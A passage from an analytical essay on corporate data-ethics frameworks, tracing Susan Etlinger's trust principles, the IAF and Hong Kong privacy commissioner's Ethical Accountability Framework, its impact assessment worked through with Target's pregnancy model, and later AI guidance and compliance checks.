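Etlinger's cross-departmental teams consist of employees and leave out the people whose data the company uses. McCoy and colleagues would include them. In their example of a mood-tracking app, the developer consults patients and mental-health professionals from the design stage onward, including about whether to share any data. They also cite a proposal for committees to review technology companies' requests for hospital data, with patients making up at least half the members. Patients may also disagree with one another, but the company would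 no longer have to guess what they want.

Hirsch and colleagues found another promising approach at a pharmaceutical company and a healthcare company. Both recorded their decisions and consulted them when similar cases came up, much as courts use precedents. This makes decisions faster and more consistent, although a company may repeat an early mistake. An interviewee at a Silicon Valley company said that the company had no such record and that its experienced staff kept leaving. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the two health companies may have had an advantage because their industries are old and heavily regulated, and so already had procedures for recording decisions.

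## How is the framework connected to later responsible-AI frameworks?

Etlinger herself extended her argument about trust from data to AI. Separately, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner worked on AI ethics directly with the IAF, the source of the framework's five principles. Other AI principles resemble these five but have no documented connection to them.

### Etlinger's later work

Etlinger had already written a report, *The Customer Experience of AI*, when TTEC, a customer-service company, interviewed her about the ethics of AI. She gave more practical advice in a guide for executives that Altimeter published in March 2019. *Ethical AI* (Etlinger, 2019) lists five issues for companies: bias, explanation, authenticity, governance and impact. Explanation means telling people why an algorithm reached a decision about them. Authenticity means using chatbots, voice agents and robots in a trustworthy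 way, which includes disclosing that they are not human.

In *Innovation + Trust*, a talk to the Casualty Actuarial Society the same year, she cut the list to bias, authenticity, explanation and "ethical use". The last referred to the lack of rules for keeping a company's products in line with its values. One of her slides helps show why explanation had become a concern. Under a traditional rule, a bank freezes a card used abroad if the customer hasn't filed a travel plan, and it can give the customer that reason. A machine-learning model might instead estimate from past data that a transaction has a 92% chance of being valid, and authorise it. If the model rejects a transaction, the bank may have no simple reason to give.

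Etlinger's biggest change from 2015 was to stop supplying the values. Neither the guide nor the talk lists the five principles or mentions the IAF. Her guide starts by having a company ask itself, "What values do we uphold?" Employees may take values more seriously if they helped choose them, but a company can also choose values that don't restrict anything it wants to do, or leave out fairness, which the 2015 framework required.

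In her guide, she also recommends consulting advocacy groups and academic ethicists, and asks whose interests the company has "assumed rather than consulted". This partly answers the objection that her earlier cross-departmental teams left out the people whose data the company used. However, her specific advice about customers is mostly to educate them through disclosures and terms of use, which is not the same as consulting them.

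The 2019 advice is stronger on how to get employees to act. Product teams should discuss possible harms before starting work on a feature and again before calling it finished. Companies should protect sales staff who warn that a customer may misuse a product. Etlinger told the actuaries that companies should audit their models, set up feedback loops and tie ethical principles to staff targets. She recognised that rewards for ethical behaviour may conflict with ordinary measures of success such as user engagement. This advice improves on a list of questions because an employee whose bonus depends on engagement has a reason not to ask them.

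Etlinger acknowledged that no standard measures of ethical behaviour existed, which makes such behaviour harder to reward. She suggested that companies check whether customers mention ethics as a reason for trusting the brand, but this would measure reputation rather than harm. More usefully, she also asked companies to track a product's effects on people and find out whether some groups suffered more than others.

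Her business argument hardly changed. She argued that trust would be "key to growth" and that ethics and growth were not in competition. In 2015 she had cited customers' distrust, and now she also cited Alphabet's and Microsoft's warnings to investors that flawed AI could hurt revenue or reputation. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about almost anything that might go wrong, so these warnings are weak evidence of how large the risk is. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, sponsored the guide, and two of the three experts Etlinger quoted worked there. Altimeter stated that the findings were independent.

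Etlinger later joined Microsoft as a director of AI and innovation. In *5 insights from the front lines of the platform shift* (2025), a Microsoft blog post promoting a company podcast, she wrote that "trust is central to adoption and use of emerging technologies." The post treats trust mainly as something a company needs before people will use its AI, whereas *The Trust Imperative* (2015) treated it as something a company earned by handling customers' data well. Her guests recommended involving legal and governance teams from the start, much as she had earlier wanted security staff to help decide data strategy.

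Other parts of the post fit the earlier framework less well. One guest, an advertising executive, praised generative AI for connecting what customers write in reviews and say in calls across their whole relationship with a brand. A customer who phones to complain may not expect the call to feed a marketing profile, so the "respectful" test would at least require a company to consider whether customers expect this use. The post does not discuss this, although a short promotional article is unlikely to cover everything its author believes. Etlinger has since left Microsoft. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) lists her as an independent adviser who also works with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

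### From the IAF to Hong Kong

In April 2018 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), which enforces Hong Kong's privacy law, began a project to find out what "ethical" or "fair" data processing meant, which parts went beyond the law and why a business would adopt it. According to IAPP's *IAF, Hong Kong DPA release ethical accountability report, framework*, the commissioner, Stephen Wong, hired the IAF to develop the answers with nearly two dozen local businesses. The PCPD published the resulting Ethical Accountability Framework on 24 October 2018. It recommended three values: respectful, beneficial and fair.

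All three words are on the IAF's earlier list of five, and the IAF did the work, so it very probably shortened its own list. This is an inference, because the PCPD does not derive the three values from the earlier five in its supporting document for the framework, its leaflet for small firms or its later AI guidance. The best evidence is that the two missing values appear as questions in the supporting document, *Data Stewardship Accountability, Data Impact Assessments and Oversight Models*. There the PCPD has companies ask whether the insights they draw from data are "progressive and sustainable", how long those insights will stay useful, and whether they could reach the same goal with less data.

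The IAF's Peter Cullen had presented the five values in Hong Kong two weeks before Etlinger's report came out, so none of this is evidence that she influenced Hong Kong. A footnote in the published supporting document also links to a file on the desktop of a user called "pcull", presumably Cullen.

The PCPD made a business case very like Etlinger's. Its *Data Ethics for Small and Medium Enterprises* (2019) told small firms that ethical use of data "makes good business sense" and that customers' trust would give them a competitive edge. But several consultancies were making that argument by 2015, and the PCPD could have taken it from any of them or developed it independently.

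Cassidy, Birch and colleagues (2019) reported that Hong Kong's banking regulator issued a circular encouraging banks to adopt the framework. The framework is not binding, but a bank is likely to take a suggestion from its supervisor more seriously than the same suggestion from a consultancy.

### How the ethical data impact assessment works

The most practical part of the Hong Kong framework is the ethical data impact assessment, a written review that a company completes before deciding whether to go ahead with a data project. Unlike an ordinary privacy impact assessment, which deals with personal data, it covers all data, including anonymous data, and considers everyone the project could affect.

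A company begins with triage to avoid spending weeks reviewing trivial projects. If a project closely resembles one the company has already assessed, it may need no further assessment. A simple new project needs a short privacy assessment, and a more complex one needs a thorough one. The company should consider the full ethical assessment for the most complex projects, especially if they could affect people significantly or make decisions without human involvement. Warning signs include scoring or monitoring people, combining datasets and using new technology such as machine learning.

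Target's pregnancy model would have needed the full assessment because it scored shoppers and inferred something about their health. The four sections would have applied roughly as follows.

1. **Purpose.** Target states its aim, which was to reach pregnant women before its competitors did. It names the person with final authority over the project and lists the laws, contracts and internal policies that apply.
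2. **Data.** Target records where each piece of data came from. Women on the baby-shower registry gave their due dates themselves, but the pregnancy scores are inferences. It also asks whether the data are sensitive and accurate enough.
3. **Impact.** Target rates the benefits to individuals and society at 1, 3 or 5 for significance, and again for likelihood. It rates the risks in the same way, and then rates how well its safeguards would reduce them.
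4. **Decision.** Target considers whether the remaining risks are necessary and in proportion to the benefits. It can go ahead, stop, or change the project to lower the risk.

Suppose Target scored the benefit of baby coupons 1 for significance and 5 for likelihood, and the risk of revealing a pregnancy 5 for significance and 3 for likelihood. If it multiplied each pair of scores, the risk would outweigh the benefit by 15 to 5. Target could then mail the coupons only to women who had asked for baby offers, which would make it much less likely to reveal a pregnancy against a woman's wishes.

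Target's actual solution was to hide the baby offers among unrelated ones, which might also have lowered the risk rating because fewer relatives would notice. But a company completing the assessment must say whether it explains how it uses people's data and lets them object. Target could not have answered yes, because it relied on customers not realising what it was doing.

The PCPD does not specify how a company should combine the ratings for significance and likelihood. Its sample formula subtracts risks from benefits to get "inherent risk", then subtracts the effectiveness of the safeguards. Taken literally, this formula means that better safeguards would lower the score, just as greater risks would. The PCPD offers it only as an illustration, and a company with its own risk-scoring system would probably use that system instead.

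The Hong Kong version's scoring improves on that of the IAF's Canadian version in one way. The Canadian version required a company's benefits to be smaller than the individual's, which is hard to judge. In Hong Kong, the company lists its own benefits but leaves them out of the score, so a large profit cannot make up for a risk to customers.

The scoring still doesn't settle conflicts between customers, because it has only one rating for the significance of the risk and one for the significance of the benefit. A bank's fraud model could score well by helping most customers slightly, even if it repeatedly blocks a few customers' payments. The PCPD does ask whether some groups would fare differently from others, and a careful assessor could rate each group separately, but a less careful one could note the difference and still give all the groups a single average rating.

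Because the company also chooses its own ratings, the PCPD recommends that people independent of the assessment, such as internal auditors or an outside consulting firm, check that employees carried out the process honestly and did not put the company's interests ahead of everyone else's. These reviewers do not decide each case again. Auditors who depend on the company for their income may find it hard to tell the board that a profitable project failed the assessment. The company should be ready to show its work to a regulator, but the framework does not require it to submit every assessment.

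### Hong Kong's AI guidance

In August 2021 the commissioner applied the same values to AI. PCPD's *Guidance on the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* credits the values to the 2018 framework and adds seven principles. Four come under "respectful": accountability, human oversight, transparency and interpretability, and data privacy. Two come under "beneficial": beneficial AI, and reliability, robustness and security. The seventh, fairness, comes under "fair".

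The IAF contributed much less to the seven principles than to the three values. The PCPD based its guidance on documents by the European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO, Japan, Singapore and the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of data-protection regulators. It had also co-chaired the assembly's working group on AI since 2019. By 2021, regulators had largely agreed on the principles elsewhere, and the PCPD used the IAF's words as headings for them.

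The PCPD's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) keeps the three values and seven principles but addresses organisations that buy AI systems instead of building them. This filled a gap, because a clinic that buys a chatbot did not choose the training data and may not know what they contain, yet its patients will hold the clinic responsible. The PCPD recommends that buyers tell potential suppliers their privacy and ethical requirements, keep an inventory of their AI systems and decide which uses they will not allow.

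The Hong Kong government has a separate Ethical AI Framework, and version 2.0, from December 2025, cites the commissioner's 2021 guidance. The citation shows familiarity with the guidance, but not that the framework's principles came from the IAF. Shared wording is even weaker evidence. *Case study Hong Kong, China*, from the United Nations smart cities initiative U4SSC, describes a set of Hong Kong AI principles that includes "Sustainability and just transition". There the phrase means planning for a system's possible effects, whereas the IAF used "sustainable" to describe how long data and conclusions stay reliable. The case study traces the principles to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Hong Kong's own laws.

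### What the commissioner's checks found

The PCPD has checked how organisations use AI in three rounds. The first ran from August 2023 to February 2024 and covered 28 organisations, about three-quarters of which used AI. The PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2025) gives the results of a larger second round. The third began in January 2026, and the PCPD published its findings that May in a statement with the same main title.

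| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations checked | 60 | 60 |
| Used AI | 48 | 57 |
| Used AI to collect or process personal data | 24 | 24 |
| *Of these 24:* | | |
| Tested their systems before use | 23 | 23 |
| Carried out a privacy impact assessment | 20 | 19 |
| Consulted the commissioner's AI guidance | 15 | 15 |
| Carried out regular audits or independent assessments | 11 | 15 |
| Mentioned AI in the notice they gave when collecting data | 7 | 7 |
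| Kept personal data collected through AI | 19 | 7 |

The PCPD found no breach of the privacy law in either round. This is reassuring about legal compliance but much weaker evidence of ethical practice, because the 2018 framework was meant to go further than the law. The PCPD counted privacy impact assessments but did not report how many organisations had completed ethical impact assessments. All 24 organisations carried out some kind of risk assessment in both years, and the main considerations included the effects on individuals and the community. The assessments also considered the effects on the organisation itself, which the 2018 model deliberately excluded from the score.

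Disclosure was the weakest area. All 24 organisations told people why they were collecting personal data, but only seven mentioned AI in that explanation, and the number was the same a year later. A customer could read the whole notice without learning that an AI system would process her data. Etlinger had complained in 2015 about this kind of notice, which meets formal requirements but leaves people uninformed.

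It is hard to tell whether the commissioner's guidance changed what organisations did. In 2025, 10 of the 12 or so organisations that had consulted the 2024 framework kept a person in control of the AI system's decisions. In 2026, all the organisations that had consulted it did so. But the difference is only about two organisations, and careful organisations are more likely to read guidance. The 2026 round also added industries such as accounting and logistics, so small changes between the years mean little. The number of organisations keeping personal data fell from 19 to seven, which is harder to dismiss, though differences in the organisations and their tools could still account for much of the fall.

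In 2026, the PCPD added advice on AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. It recommends that organisations give an agent only the access it needs for its task and take care when installing add-ons.

### Comparison with principles written for AI

Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls proposed five well-known AI principles in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). They compared six earlier sets, none of them the IAF's, and found that most of the content fitted four principles long used in medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for it. The overlap with Etlinger's five principles is easy to explain without assuming that Floridi and Cowls borrowed from them, because people have judged medical treatments by their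 benefits and fairness for decades.

| Five principles (2015) | Floridi and Cowls (2019) | PCPD's AI principles (2021) | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | Beneficence, non-maleficence | Beneficial AI | Floridi and Cowls make avoiding harm a principle of its own |
| Progressive | No equivalent | Data privacy, in part | The AI lists do not require better results than a simpler method would give |
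| Sustainable | No close equivalent | Reliability, robustness and security | A system must also withstand errors and attacks |
| Respectful | Autonomy, and privacy under non-maleficence | Data privacy, human oversight | People must be able to overrule the system |
| Fair | Justice | Fairness | Little difference in the basic idea |
| No separate principle | Explicability | Transparency and interpretability, accountability | People can ask how a system reached its decision |

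Some of the additions reflect what AI systems can do. In the Target case, a statistician built the model and marketers decided what to mail, so there was less need for a principle requiring human oversight. A system that rejects loan applications by itself needs someone with the power to step in, and the PCPD wants more human involvement as the risk rises. Robustness also matters more, because an attacker can corrupt the data a system learns from, which could make its results dangerous even if the company keeps the model up to date.

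Accountability is less of an addition than it appears in the table, because the IAF treated it as the basis of the whole approach and so did not list it among the five values. Explanation is a bigger change, because Etlinger's 2015 demands focused on telling customers what data a company collected and how it used them. A bank could meet those demands in full without being able to tell an applicant why its model had rejected her.

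The AI lists also omit something useful by leaving out "progressive". The PCPD's data privacy principle covers part of it, because it requires companies to follow Hong Kong's privacy law, which bars them from collecting more personal data than they need. A shop whose chatbot required customers' names before telling them its opening hours would probably break that rule. But the progressive test also requires results that are materially better than a simpler method would give. Suppose the shop lawfully uses purchase records in a machine-learning model to decide who gets a discount, and a simple rule applied to the same records would work just as well. The model could meet all seven of the PCPD's principles and still fail the progressive test.
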